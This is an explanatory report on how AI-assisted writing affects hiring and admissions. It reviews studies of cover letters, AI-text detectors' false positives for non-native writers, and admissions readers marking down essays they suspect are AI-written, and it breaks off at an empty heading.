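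ChatGPT improved the letters by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the weakest letters improved most. But the gains came in the opening and closing paragraphs. The recruiters' willingness to interview someone depended mostly on how clear the letter was and how well it explained their motivation. ChatGPT didn't detectably improve either, even though students kept asking it for help with motivation. It removed more than a third of the grammatical errors, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

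ChatGPT had no detectable effect on the chance of an interview. But there were so few students that it could have cut the odds of a strong recommendation for interview by more than half, or more than doubled them. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old, so a recruiter can't assume that the result holds for motivation paragraphs written with newer models.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters hired online, about two-thirds of them in the UK and the rest elsewhere in Europe, graded letters from the first experiment. When asked which letters ChatGPT had helped with, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Abbas Nejad and colleagues told some recruiters which letters were AI-assisted. Those recruiters didn't mark the AI-assisted letters down, but they were keener to interview people who had written without help than were recruiters who knew only that some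 letters were AI-assisted.

When the number of interviews is fixed, rewarding one group in this way still produces an AI penalty, a drop in an applicant's chances associated with submitting AI-written text. The preference was strongest for the best letters, but that finding comes from only four letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without, so an oddity in any one of them could have affected it.

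### If clear writing reveals ability

Good writing might matter simply because readers can understand it, rather than because it is hard to produce, as assumed so far. A programmer with ten years' experience may describe that experience so badly that an employer misses it. Fixing the sentences would then make the application more informative.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment that Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton ran on an online labour platform in 2021, before ChatGPT. They gave a random group of job-seekers a writing assistant that corrected the spelling and grammar of their CVs but didn't write anything itself. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, the assistant improved job-seekers' chances of getting work, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. If the errors had been a useful sign of weak workers, removing them should have led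 employers to hire more weak workers and be less satisfied.

If clarity is what matters, discounting polished writing is a mistake. It discards information and does the most harm to able people who write badly without help, many of whom are non-native writers. The sensible policy would be to encourage everyone to use an editing tool and then judge what the text says.

But the result may not carry over to tools that write the whole text. Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out that the 2021 experiment involved CVs of about 70 words, mostly by people whose first language wasn't English, and that employers then had no reason to suspect AI. The CVs also had many more errors to fix, with an error rate of 8.0% without help, compared with 2.8% among the Dutch universities' students. Galdin and Silbert included clear English in their score partly to test this explanation. Before ChatGPT, employers of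 coders paid for tailoring but showed no detectable willingness to pay for the four reusable qualities, including clear English.

Both explanations can be right, depending on whom AI helps most. In the model that Cowgill and colleagues use, AI makes screening worse if it improves experts' and non-experts' pitches by similar amounts, or helps non-experts somewhat more, because the pitches then look alike. If it helps experts much more, their pitches stand out and screening improves. ChatGPT helped non-experts more among writers from English-speaking countries but experts more among writers from other countries, perhaps because those experts knew the vocabulary of their field and could guide the chatbot even when their general English was weak. There is some evidence that readers judged writers from these other countries more accurately as a result, although the improvement was statistically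 significant on only one of two measures.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), a theoretical paper on hiring, draws a similar distinction between help that makes a CV clearer and help that weakens its link to the applicant's productive qualities. Galdin and Silbert add that the applicant's motive matters. Everyone gains when an applicant uses an LLM to explain better what kind of work would suit them, but an applicant competing with sixty others for any job at all will use it to look as good as possible.

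A gatekeeper can test which explanation fits its own applicants. After the decision, it would ask them whether they had AI help and what kind, promising not to use the answers against them. Then it would compare the later performance of selected applicants whose texts got the same score. If those who had help do worse, the help made them look more able than they were. If they do equally well, their texts reflected their ability accurately, and there is no reason to discount the texts.

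Workers sent three-quarters of the letters written with Freelancer.com's tool within a minute. Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to win a job when they spent longer revising the draft. The revising may not have helped, since workers may take more care over jobs that suit them. Still, a revised AI draft may contain information that an untouched one doesn't.

### Nationality, sex and income

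These studies provide much more evidence about ability than about disadvantaged groups. Galdin and Silbert report that in their simulation, hiring rates change far less between visible groups, such as workers from different regions, than between levels of ability. That is mildly reassuring, but the simulation assumes that employers' preferences between these groups stay fixed. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers from South Asia had to bid about $49 less than workers from English-speaking countries to be equally attractive, even with an equally good proposal and the same reputation. They can't tell how much of this gap is prejudice and how much is a belief about skills that proposals don't show. If employers who lose faith in letters start to rely more on nationality, as employers under "ban the box" laws relied more on race, the simulation would not capture that change.

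Abbas Nejad and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how much ChatGPT helped, but with 137 students, their study could have detected only a very large difference. Freelancer.com's records don't include family income, so the studies based on them can't show whether poorer applicants gain because AI replaces paid editors or lose because selectors stop trusting the writing.

The evidence is thinnest for the applicants with the most at stake. Most of it concerns short freelance contracts, and much of it dates from 2023. Freelancers have public reviews that employers can use when letters no longer predict ability. Cui and colleagues note that first-time job-seekers and university applicants may have no equivalent, in which case losing the letter as a signal would hurt them more.

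## Using AI-text detectors: do they wrongly flag non-native writers?

A gatekeeper who doesn't want to discount every letter can try to discount only the ones that AI wrote, using detectors that several companies sell. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it labels as AI-written, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts it labels as human-written. False positives hurt honest applicants, and they are especially unfair if they fall mainly on one group.

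A widely reported 2023 study found that detectors flagged most of its essays by non-native English writers as AI-written. The best commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes, and a test on real admissions essays found no extra errors for non-native writers. But quality varies widely between products, and a commercial detector in a 2026 study still flagged nearly a quarter of the essays from the 2023 study.

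### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM writes by giving a probability to each possible next word, so a detector can run an existing text through an LLM and record the probability of each word the writer chose. The usual summary is perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the four words of a phrase have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64, the fourth root of that is about 1/2.8, and the perplexity is about 2.8. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 1/64 doubles the perplexity to about 5.7. LLMs tend to pick likely words, so low perplexity suggests that an LLM wrote the text. Some detectors also measure "burstiness", which is how much the text varies from sentence to sentence, because human writing tends to vary more than an LLM's.

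People who write plainly also produce predictable text, so this method can mistake their writing for an LLM's. A learner who knows only one word for "important" will use it every time, and an LLM will give it a high probability. A native speaker might write "pressing" or "thorny" instead, which raises the perplexity.

Other detectors, such as the free research tool Binoculars, compare the probabilities that two LLMs give to the same text. Some passages are predictable whoever writes them, so low perplexity alone is weak evidence of AI writing. The comparison provides a benchmark for how predictable such a passage should be.

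Developers train a classifier on labeled texts by people and by LLMs, and the software finds whatever distinguishes the two. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, Hao (2026) warns that the most accurate classifiers are also the hardest to explain, and that their accuracy can fall sharply on new questions, new kinds of writing or text from an LLM that wasn't in the training data. By the same logic, a classifier trained on few texts by non-native writers may mistake features of their writing for signs of AI.

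These methods overlap, since a classifier can use perplexity as an input. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers.

Pasting an essay into ChatGPT and asking whether AI wrote it doesn't work, because Hao says this produces many false positives and false negatives. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output, can show that a text came from that model. But the absence of a watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because the writer may have used a different model or removed the pattern by editing. Records of keystrokes and revisions also help, but only if applicants write in software that the selectors control.

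A selector who asks a few fixed questions can also generate a couple of hundred AI answers to each one and check whether submissions overlap with them. Hao describes this method for standardised tests. A university that asks the same five questions every year could try it, though applicants' answers about their own lives would probably overlap less.

### The 2023 study

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven popular detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about age 13). The TOEFL is a test of English that many universities require of foreign applicants. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

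Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that vocabulary was the cause. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, and the average false-positive rate fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the word choices in the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The second half of this test is weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT had rewritten the American essays, so a detector that flagged them wasn't entirely wrong. But that can't explain the first half, in which ChatGPT's changes made the essays look more human. A non-native writer in 2023 who wrote an essay without AI could therefore have lowered the risk of being accused of using it by having ChatGPT revise the essay.

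The difference in predictability also appears among published researchers. Liang and colleagues also examined 1,574 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference whose deadlines fell before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English isn't the native language wrote more predictable abstracts, even when reviewers rated the papers similarly.

The essay comparison used small samples, and the two groups differed in age, topic and setting as well as in first language. Most of the detectors were also built on GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and Liang and colleagues cautioned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently.

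### Later tests in English

In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL, reported the opposite result for the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Their detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy and showed no evidence of bias against non-native writers. ETS was evaluating its own software, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. Hao, who also works at ETS, points out that a standardised test has known questions, fixed conditions and a large archive of genuine answers. A detector trained on that archive can learn how non-native writers answer the same question without AI. The general-purpose detectors in Liang's study weren't trained on such an archive, and neither is one that a university buys to check personal statements.

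Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported that the detector flagged non-native writers significantly more often only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley (2026) in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. Even if it's right, non-native applicants could still be flagged more often, because many cover letters and short application answers are under 300 words.

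However, one later study, *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025), found that errors by GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT fell disproportionately on non-native authors and on certain disciplines. It tested the tools on abstracts from 72 journal articles published before ChatGPT, half by authors at institutions in English-speaking countries and half by authors elsewhere. But with 36 abstracts in each group, a single abstract changes a group's error rate by almost three percentage points. An institution's location is also a rough guide to an author's first language.

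In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a much larger test of three commercial detectors, using 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and AI-written counterparts. With a cut-off in the middle of each detector's scale, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and Pangram none. All three wrongly flagged almost none of the 192 résumés in the set. Errors were more common in short texts such as product reviews, where GPTZero's rate rose to 2.4%.

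Epoch AI tested the versions of the same three products available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 4% overall and 10% of the fiction. Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

Neither study reports results by first language, so neither shows how non-native writers fare. The human texts in both studies came from public sources, which the vendors may have used for training. A detector could therefore make more mistakes on private documents such as application essays.

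### Why errors can make a text look human

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated Liang's comparison in Czech and found that essays by non-native writers were less predictable than essays by native ones. Non-native writers have a smaller vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable, but they also make more mistakes, which make it less predictable because an LLM gives a low probability to a misspelt word or a wrong ending. Vocabulary seems to have the larger effect in English, and mistakes in Czech, where words have many more endings to get wrong.

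If so, careful applicants who write in English may be more at risk from detectors that rely on perplexity. A spell-checker removes a non-native writer's mistakes but leaves the plain vocabulary in place, so the corrected letter could look more machine-made than the draft. In the Czech data, more proficient non-native writers produced more predictable text than less proficient ones.

Al Ali and colleagues tested three detectors and found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech. But a detector they had trained themselves wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the essays by proficient non-native writers and two-thirds of those by native writers aged 16 to 18. The commercial detector Plagramme flagged only 2 of 100 essays by less advanced non-native writers and 1 of 100 by native children.

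They then ran Plagramme on Liang's English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the American ones. That rate is much better than 61%, but the gap between the two groups would still be unacceptable in an admissions office. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, so some other feature of the TOEFL essays must have caused the errors. A vendor's assurance that its product doesn't use perplexity therefore doesn't show that the product is fair.

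### The same manuscripts, thirteen detectors

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers with their professionally edited versions, rather than comparing different groups of writers. The documents came from Wordvice, an editing service that employs one of the three researchers, and more than a third were edited for admission applications. The study tested 13 detectors, and the table shows how often some of them flagged documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which people must have written themselves.

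| Detector | Method | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability alone | 100% | 100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | How sharply predictability changes when the wording does | 25% | 32% |
| Binoculars | Two LLMs compared | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93% | 94% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88% | 86% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 17% | 8% |

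Some of these figures are uncertain. For instance, the rates for RADAR are given as 76% and 70% elsewhere in the paper. But the differences between detectors are far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

The extreme rates reflect the cut-off as much as the detector. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without tuning the cut-off for each tool. If a detector flags every document, 0.5 is clearly the wrong cut-off for it. But a user who leaves a free tool on its default setting could make the same mistake.

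Some detectors in the study flagged non-native writers at very high rates, but the study had no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether those detectors flag non-native writers more often. It also didn't test commercial detectors. Its most useful finding is that the same human edits raised a document's AI score on some detectors and lowered it on others. A detector's score therefore depends partly on style, even when the author and content stay the same.

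Detectors could also disadvantage other groups because of their writing style. Chambers and Kelley compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut the posts to equal length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, and posting in an autism forum is only a rough sign that a writer is autistic. Perplexity was slightly higher in the autism forums, so predictable wording doesn't explain their higher flag rate.

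That study used a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so it can't show how current products treat autistic writers. The detector's error rate in one setting is also a poor guide to its error rate in another. At the same cut-off of 0.5, versions of it flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts, 93% of Park's manuscripts and 95% of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test. The difference may come from the type of text or from how the researchers set up the software.

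### A test on real admissions essays

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It uses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. The applications span six years, and those from the first three were due before ChatGPT could have had much effect, so almost any flag on those essays is a false positive. The essays were also private, so detector vendors are unlikely to have trained on them.

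Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged by GPTZero only if the detector labelled it "AI", rather than "mixed" or "human", with high confidence. By this standard, GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from an average of 0.8% of applicants. The figure for Pangram's "AI" label was 0.3%. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English-test scores.

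This is good news, but it doesn't prove that the rates are equal. Only about thirty applicants (0.8%) were wrongly flagged, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The applicants were also applying to a competitive graduate programme taught in English, so their English was probably better than that of many people who apply for jobs or undergraduate places. The researchers ran the test themselves, but GPTZero's makers gave them free access to the detector.

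### What to conclude about each type

Detectors that measure only a text's predictability are unsuitable for choosing between people. They can be expected to penalise plain English because it is predictable, and they did worst in Park's test.

Tools that compare two LLMs look more promising. Binoculars flagged almost none of Park's non-native writers, so it can't have wrongly flagged them much more often than native writers at that cut-off. But Park and colleagues didn't test it on AI-written text, so it may have avoided false positives only because it rarely flags anything.

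Trained classifiers range from nearly useless to very accurate. The free ones in Park's test wrongly flagged between a sixth and nine-tenths of documents, while Pangram wrongly flagged under 1% in three separate studies. GPTZero did about as well even though it uses perplexity, so a product can use that measure without large errors if its makers combine it with enough other information and set the cut-off carefully. A buyer therefore can't judge whether a commercial detector is safe to use from its method alone, and needs that product's false-positive rates on similar documents, measured separately for native and non-native writers.

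### From errors per essay to errors per applicant

Vendors usually quote an error rate per document, but an applicant may submit several essays. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an honest applicant who submits five essays has a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of being flagged at least once.

Isley and colleagues' data match this closely. On GPTZero's loosest setting, which counts "mixed" labels at any confidence, the false-positive rate in 2021 was 1.0% per essay and 4.7% per applicant.

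Requiring two flagged essays before acting would help a great deal if errors were independent, since only about one honest applicant in a thousand would have two. But suppose the errors all fall on the 1% of applicants whose natural style sets the detector off every time. The error rate per essay is still 1%, and fewer applicants are flagged than if errors were independent, but each of them gets five flags out of five. A selector would probably take that as overwhelming evidence, even though all five flags result from the same mistake.

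Consulting several detectors has a similar problem, because they can make the same mistakes. All seven detectors in Liang's study wrongly flagged the same 20% of the TOEFL essays, compared with at most about 3% if their errors had been independent.

A low average error rate can also hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 4,200 native and 1,800 non-native writers all write their own application essays, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the native writers (42 people) and 3% of the non-native writers (54 people). The overall error rate is only 1.6%, which a vendor could present as a success, but non-native writers are 30% of the applicants and 56% of the people wrongly flagged.

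### Equal accuracy can still produce unequal flags

Now suppose the detector is equally accurate for everyone, catching 95% of applicants who use AI and wrongly flagging 1% of those who don't. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 70% of the first group and 40% of the second use AI. These rates of AI use are close to what Isley and colleagues found among international and domestic applicants in 2025. The detector flags 668 people in the first group and 386 in the second. If the selector rejects everyone flagged, the first group loses far more applicants, even though someone who didn't use AI faces the same risk in either group.

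Whether this is unfair depends on the rule. If the gatekeeper has clearly banned AI, nearly everyone flagged has broken the rule, and arguably chose to. But the ban may be much harder on non-native writers, who may lose the only editor they can afford, than on native writers, who lose a convenience.

Detectors make this worse because they flag AI-edited text much more often than human-edited text. Binoculars flagged only 0.1% of Park's documents after a professional had edited them. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT polished letters that people had written to a journal. Detectors classed 97% to 100% of the originals as human but flagged 75% to 85% of the polished versions. The two results aren't directly comparable because the detectors and documents differed, but the gap is very large.

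A gatekeeper who allows AI for editing but not for writing will struggle to enforce that rule with current detectors, which, as Jabarian and Imas note, can't tell at which stage of the writing someone used an LLM. Some detectors label a text "mixed", but that label is much less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted that label as evidence of AI, Pangram's false-positive rate rose from 0.3% of applicants to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

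The share of flagged applicants who are honest also depends on how common AI use is. If half of 1,000 applicants use AI, the same detector flags 475 AI users and 5 honest applicants, so about 1% of those flagged are honest. If only 2% use AI, it flags 19 AI users and about 10 honest applicants, so about a third of those flagged are honest. A flag should therefore carry less weight where AI use is rare.

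### Who benefits when detectors miss disguised text

All these examples assume that applicants don't try to avoid detection. Every study here that tested disguised AI text found that detectors missed more of it. In Epoch AI's test, the three commercial products missed 1% or less of ordinary AI text but 10% to 18% of text made to look less typical. Jabarian and Imas found that one product still caught nearly all the disguised text, while another missed about half or more.

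None of these studies looked at which applicants disguise their text. Disguising it is easier for applicants who know that the selector uses a detector, have time to experiment, or can pay for help. Someone who openly relies on a free chatbot for grammar is easier to catch than someone who had AI write the whole essay and then disguised it. If the applicants who can disguise their text most easily are the ones who do, a detector will penalize the less informed and less well advised, who may also be poorer.

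Selectors may also come to trust essays that pass the detector. If some of those essays are disguised AI text, the most determined rule-breakers keep the benefit of AI and no longer have to compete with many of their rivals.

### Choosing and using a detector

A gatekeeper should first decide whether it needs a detector. If applicants may use AI freely, a flag is irrelevant. If AI is banned but the gatekeeper has no time to follow up on flags, it will either ignore them or treat them as proof. Price is less of an obstacle, since checking 30,000 essays would cost between about $700 and $1,700 at the average fees that Jabarian and Imas calculated in 2025.

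Published tests can help a gatekeeper narrow its choice of detector, but the best test uses its own archive. It can run each detector on applications from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as Isley and colleagues did, and compare false-positive rates by first language. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 3%, it would need about 770 applicants in each group. A smaller organisation could pool its archive with others or ask the vendor for results by first language. Vendors can change their products without notice, so the gatekeeper should record which version it tested and repeat the test after an update.

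A higher cut-off produces fewer false positives but misses more AI text. Jabarian and Imas suggest first choosing the highest acceptable false-positive rate, which they call a policy cap, and then adjusting the cut-off to meet it. The cap should apply per applicant rather than per essay, because applicants bear the consequences. If the cap is 0.5% of honest applicants and each submits five essays, the false-positive rate per essay must be about 0.1%. The cap should also apply to the group with the highest false-positive rate. In the example with 4,200 native and 1,800 non-native applicants, a 2% cap on the average rate would allow a 3% rate for non-native writers.

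With a good detector, a stricter cut-off misses only slightly more AI text. When Jabarian and Imas raised Pangram's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, its false-positive rate fell from 0.1% to zero, and the share of AI text it missed rose from around 1% to between 2% and 4%. The increase in missed text is larger with other products and with disguised text. Selectors should also avoid running a detector on very short answers and treat "mixed" labels as no result.

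Even a very accurate detector gives only a probability, so a flag should lead to a further check before anyone rejects the applicant. Selectors could ask the applicant to discuss the essay or to write something short under supervision. Asking admissions staff whether the essay sounds like AI is a weak check, because they are far less accurate than commercial detectors. A programme can't interview everyone it flags if more than half its applicants submit AI-written essays, as in the latest year of Isley's data. It could instead run the detector only on people it is about to admit, which would also spare most honest applicants any risk of a false accusation.

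The extra check also takes up wrongly flagged applicants' time and puts them under suspicion. In the earlier example, most of these applicants are non-native writers, who may do worse in a conversation in English than they did on paper. The interviewer should therefore ask about the content of the essay and not mark them on fluency.

A plagiarism checker can show the passage that someone copied. As Chambers and Kelley note, an AI-text detector can't produce anything comparable, so an accused applicant has no evidence to examine or rebut. A fair appeal therefore can't require the applicant to explain the score. The selector should tell applicants which text the detector flagged and let them submit drafts, a document's revision history or other writing. Missing drafts shouldn't count against them, since few people keep records to prove that they wrote their own essay. Someone who didn't make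 the original decision should hear the appeal, and it has to finish while the place, job or grant is still available.

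## When reviewers mark down writing they believe is AI-written

Many selectors who distrust AI-written text give lower marks to whatever sounds like ChatGPT, without ever running a detector. At one American master's programme, applicants with AI-written essays got in slightly less often than similar applicants without them. Readers there could partly recognise AI writing, but they also suspected that AI had written about a third of the human-written essays.

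It is less clear whether some groups lose more than others. One study of undergraduate admissions suggests that poorer applicants do, but its figures can be interpreted in more than one way.

### A ban that most applicants broke

Isley and colleagues provide the best evidence, using the 7,462 applications to a public policy programme on which they also tested detectors. The programme had always required applicants to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. GPTZero nevertheless labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 22% of applicants in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025 the rate was 69.3% among international applicants and 38.6% among domestic ones.

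The true rates are probably higher, because these figures count only essays that the detector classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. Younger applicants used AI more. AI use hardly varied with verbal test scores, so it wasn't concentrated among weak writers.

The essays also got better. An LLM graded each one on seven qualities, including grammar, voice and evidence of leadership, and Isley and colleagues weighted the grades to match the judgments of five admissions officers. The weighted scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings. After ChatGPT's release, grammar, style and clarity improved a great deal, and by 2025 the improvement was about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones. Content improved less, and some of that improvement had begun before ChatGPT.

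### How large the penalty was

In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, an applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay. But people who use AI may be weaker applicants in other ways, so Isley and colleagues used about 400 other facts from each file, such as grades, work history and the strength of recommendation letters, to predict each applicant's number of AI-written essays and chance of admission. They then checked whether applicants with more AI-written essays than predicted got in less often than predicted.

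Each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 2.7. AI users submitted 2.3 such essays on average, so they lost about 3.5 points each. At a programme that admits one applicant in five, that would be about a sixth of an applicant's chances.

When Isley and colleagues also held essay quality fixed, the fall grew to 2.6 points per essay, or 6 points for the typical AI user. This is probably because AI improved the essays, which offset part of the penalty in the first estimate. The quality-adjusted estimate is closer to the penalty for AI use itself, but it is less reliable because AI use also changes quality. Pangram's labels gave similar results, with falls of 1.6 points instead of 1.5 before the quality adjustment and 2.2 instead of 2.6 after it.

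The main reason to doubt the remaining estimate is that measured differences between applicants accounted for four-fifths of the original 7.7 points, so unmeasured differences could account for some of the rest. For instance, someone who leaves an essay to a chatbot may care less about this programme, and that may show elsewhere in the file in ways that the 400 variables miss.

Isley and colleagues report no admission results for 2025 because the programme overhauled its process after seeing the early findings.

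### Whether international applicants paid more

Isley and colleagues estimated the penalty separately by year, detector and how strictly they defined AI use, but not by nationality. Their study therefore doesn't show whether readers penalized international applicants more or less than domestic applicants for AI-written essays.

Like flags from a detector that is equally accurate for both groups, an equal penalty for AI use would hurt international applicants more as a group, because more of them use AI. If every AI user lost 3.5 points relative to a similar non-user, the 2025 rates of use would put international applicants an average of about 1.1 points further behind domestic ones than if AI use made no difference. The real figure could be smaller, since AI improved international applicants' essays more, or larger if readers are quicker to suspect someone with a foreign name.

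### How well readers recognise AI writing

The programme did not run essays through a detector or investigate suspected violations, so any penalty for AI use itself had to come from readers who thought they recognised it. Isley and colleagues tested this by giving five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written.

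The officers' accuracy, measured by AUC ("area under the curve"), was 0.70. Given a random AI-written essay and a random human-written one, an officer would be more suspicious of the AI-written one about 70% of the time, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect judgment 1. One of the five officers gave nearly every essay the same rating, so applicants' chances of coming under suspicion depended partly on who read their file.

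Of the essays that officers placed on the AI side of the scale, 32% were human-written. The published shares imply that officers suspected about 71% of the AI-written essays and 33% of the human-written ones. A larger share of their suspicions would be wrong in a real round, because half the test essays were AI-written, compared with only 22% of the programme's essays in 2024. If readers suspected the programme's essays at the same rates, about three in five of the essays they suspected would not have been written wholly or mainly by AI.

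The more reviewers suspected that AI had written an essay, the lower they rated it. Each step up the six-point suspicion scale went with a quality rating about 0.11 points lower, also on a six-point scale, after adjusting for the LLM's assessment of quality and the applicant's background. Essays judged "very likely AI" were therefore rated about half a point lower than comparable essays judged "very likely human". After accounting for suspicion, whether AI had written the essay made no detectable difference to its rating. If this is right, an honest applicant whom reviewers suspect loses as many points as an equally suspected applicant who used AI.

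But the officers gave both ratings after reading the same essay, so some may have disliked an essay first and then blamed AI for what they disliked. The result is also barely statistically significant.

### Poorer applicants at an engineering school

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, examined income, which Isley and colleagues did not. They studied 81,663 first-year applications to a selective American engineering school from the 2019–20 to 2023–24 rounds. They used fee waivers, which require documented financial need, to identify low-income applicants.

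They had no record of who used AI, so they estimated it from the wording. They had the LLM GPT-4o write about 29,000 essays in answer to the same questions, and compared these with genuine essays from before ChatGPT. For each new essay, they estimated which blend of the two kinds of writing best matched its words. A score of 0 means the essay looks entirely human, and 0.10 means it looks like a blend of 90% human writing and 10% LLM writing.

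In 2023–24 the average AI-use score was 0.102 for applicants with a fee waiver and 0.080 for the rest. Essays from before ChatGPT already scored between 0.03 and 0.05, so perhaps half of each average is error. About 40% of each group scored zero. The groups differed in heavy use (a score above 0.13), which Lee and colleagues found among 22.7% of applicants with a waiver and 18.7% of those without. Poorer applicants were apparently no more likely to use AI at all, but those who did relied on it more. One would expect this if chatbots replace the tutors and essay coaches whom richer families hire.

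Higher scores were associated with worse results in both groups, after adjusting for grades, test scores, sex, type of school, honours and whether the applicant's parents had been to college. The association was about twice as strong for applicants with a waiver. At a score of 0.13, their odds of success (including a place on the waiting list) were 22% lower than those of similar applicants with a score of zero. For applicants without a waiver, the odds were 11% lower.

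Comparing the two groups by odds can be misleading, because they started with very different chances of success. The table shows the result of applying each fall in odds to the group's average success rate.

| | With a fee waiver | Without a fee waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, 2023–24 | 12.3% | 26.3% |
| Fall in odds at a score of 0.13 | 22% | 11% |
| Success rate after that fall | 9.8% | 24.0% |
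| Fall in percentage points | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Among heavy users, almost as many applicants would miss out without a waiver (23 in every 1,000) as with one (25 in every 1,000). But applicants with a waiver would lose a fifth of their chances, while the others would lose less than a tenth. "Twice the penalty" is therefore a fair description of the relative loss in chances, but not of the number of applicants who would miss out.

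### Why the widening gap isn't evidence about AI

Lee and colleagues also report that the gap in success rates between the two groups grew from 10.7 points before ChatGPT to 14.0 points after it. They tested whether AI caused the increase with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event, and researchers can check this by seeing whether they moved in parallel beforehand.

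Lee and colleagues found that the gap between applicants with and without a waiver didn't change between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, when AI use rose sharply, after adjusting for applicants' credentials. When they compared each round with the next, the only significant change came between 2022 and 2023. They count the 2023 round as before ChatGPT, because its deadline fell a month after the release and their estimates of AI use were still flat. Applicants with a waiver did unusually well in the 2022 round, probably because the university had stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic.

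Lee and colleagues therefore make no causal claim about the gap. Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that heavier AI use and a larger penalty help explain it, but their own check shows that the gap had already widened, so these factors cannot explain the widening. The stronger association in the 2024 data is a separate finding and still stands.

### Why AI users did worse

The best-supported explanation for the penalty at the master's programme is that officers suspected applicants of using AI. They could recognise AI writing to some extent, and they gave lower marks when they thought an essay was AI-written. The penalty also grew when Isley and colleagues held essay quality fixed, so it's hard to attribute to bad essays.

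Suspicion could also explain why the association was stronger for poorer applicants. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which admissions readers distrusted a highly polished essay if it didn't fit the rest of the file. A reader may find a flawless essay harder to believe when it comes with average grades from a struggling school than when the applicant attends an expensive private school. But this explanation is a guess, because Lee and colleagues had no data on what readers thought.

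Poorer applicants may also use AI less well. Lee and colleagues cite other studies that found richer students give chatbots more sophisticated instructions, so their essays may have fewer obvious traces of AI. Among applicants with a score above zero, those with a waiver wrote essays that were 3% shorter and had a less varied vocabulary. But adjusting for eleven measures of length, vocabulary and complexity shrank the difference between the groups by only 7%. These measures don't distinguish specific memories from platitudes, so weaker use of AI could still matter.

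Unmeasured differences are a bigger problem at the engineering school than at the master's programme, because Lee and colleagues adjusted for far less. Their listed controls don't include recommendation letters, for example. They fitted the model only to the 2023–24 round, but it would help to fit it to essays from before ChatGPT too, some of which score above zero by accident. If the applicants who wrote those essays also did worse, especially the poorer ones, readers' dislike of AI couldn't be the reason.

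Reviewers' suspicion probably hurts applicants who use AI somewhat. The claim that it hurts poorer AI users more is plausible but unproven.

### Whom readers suspect

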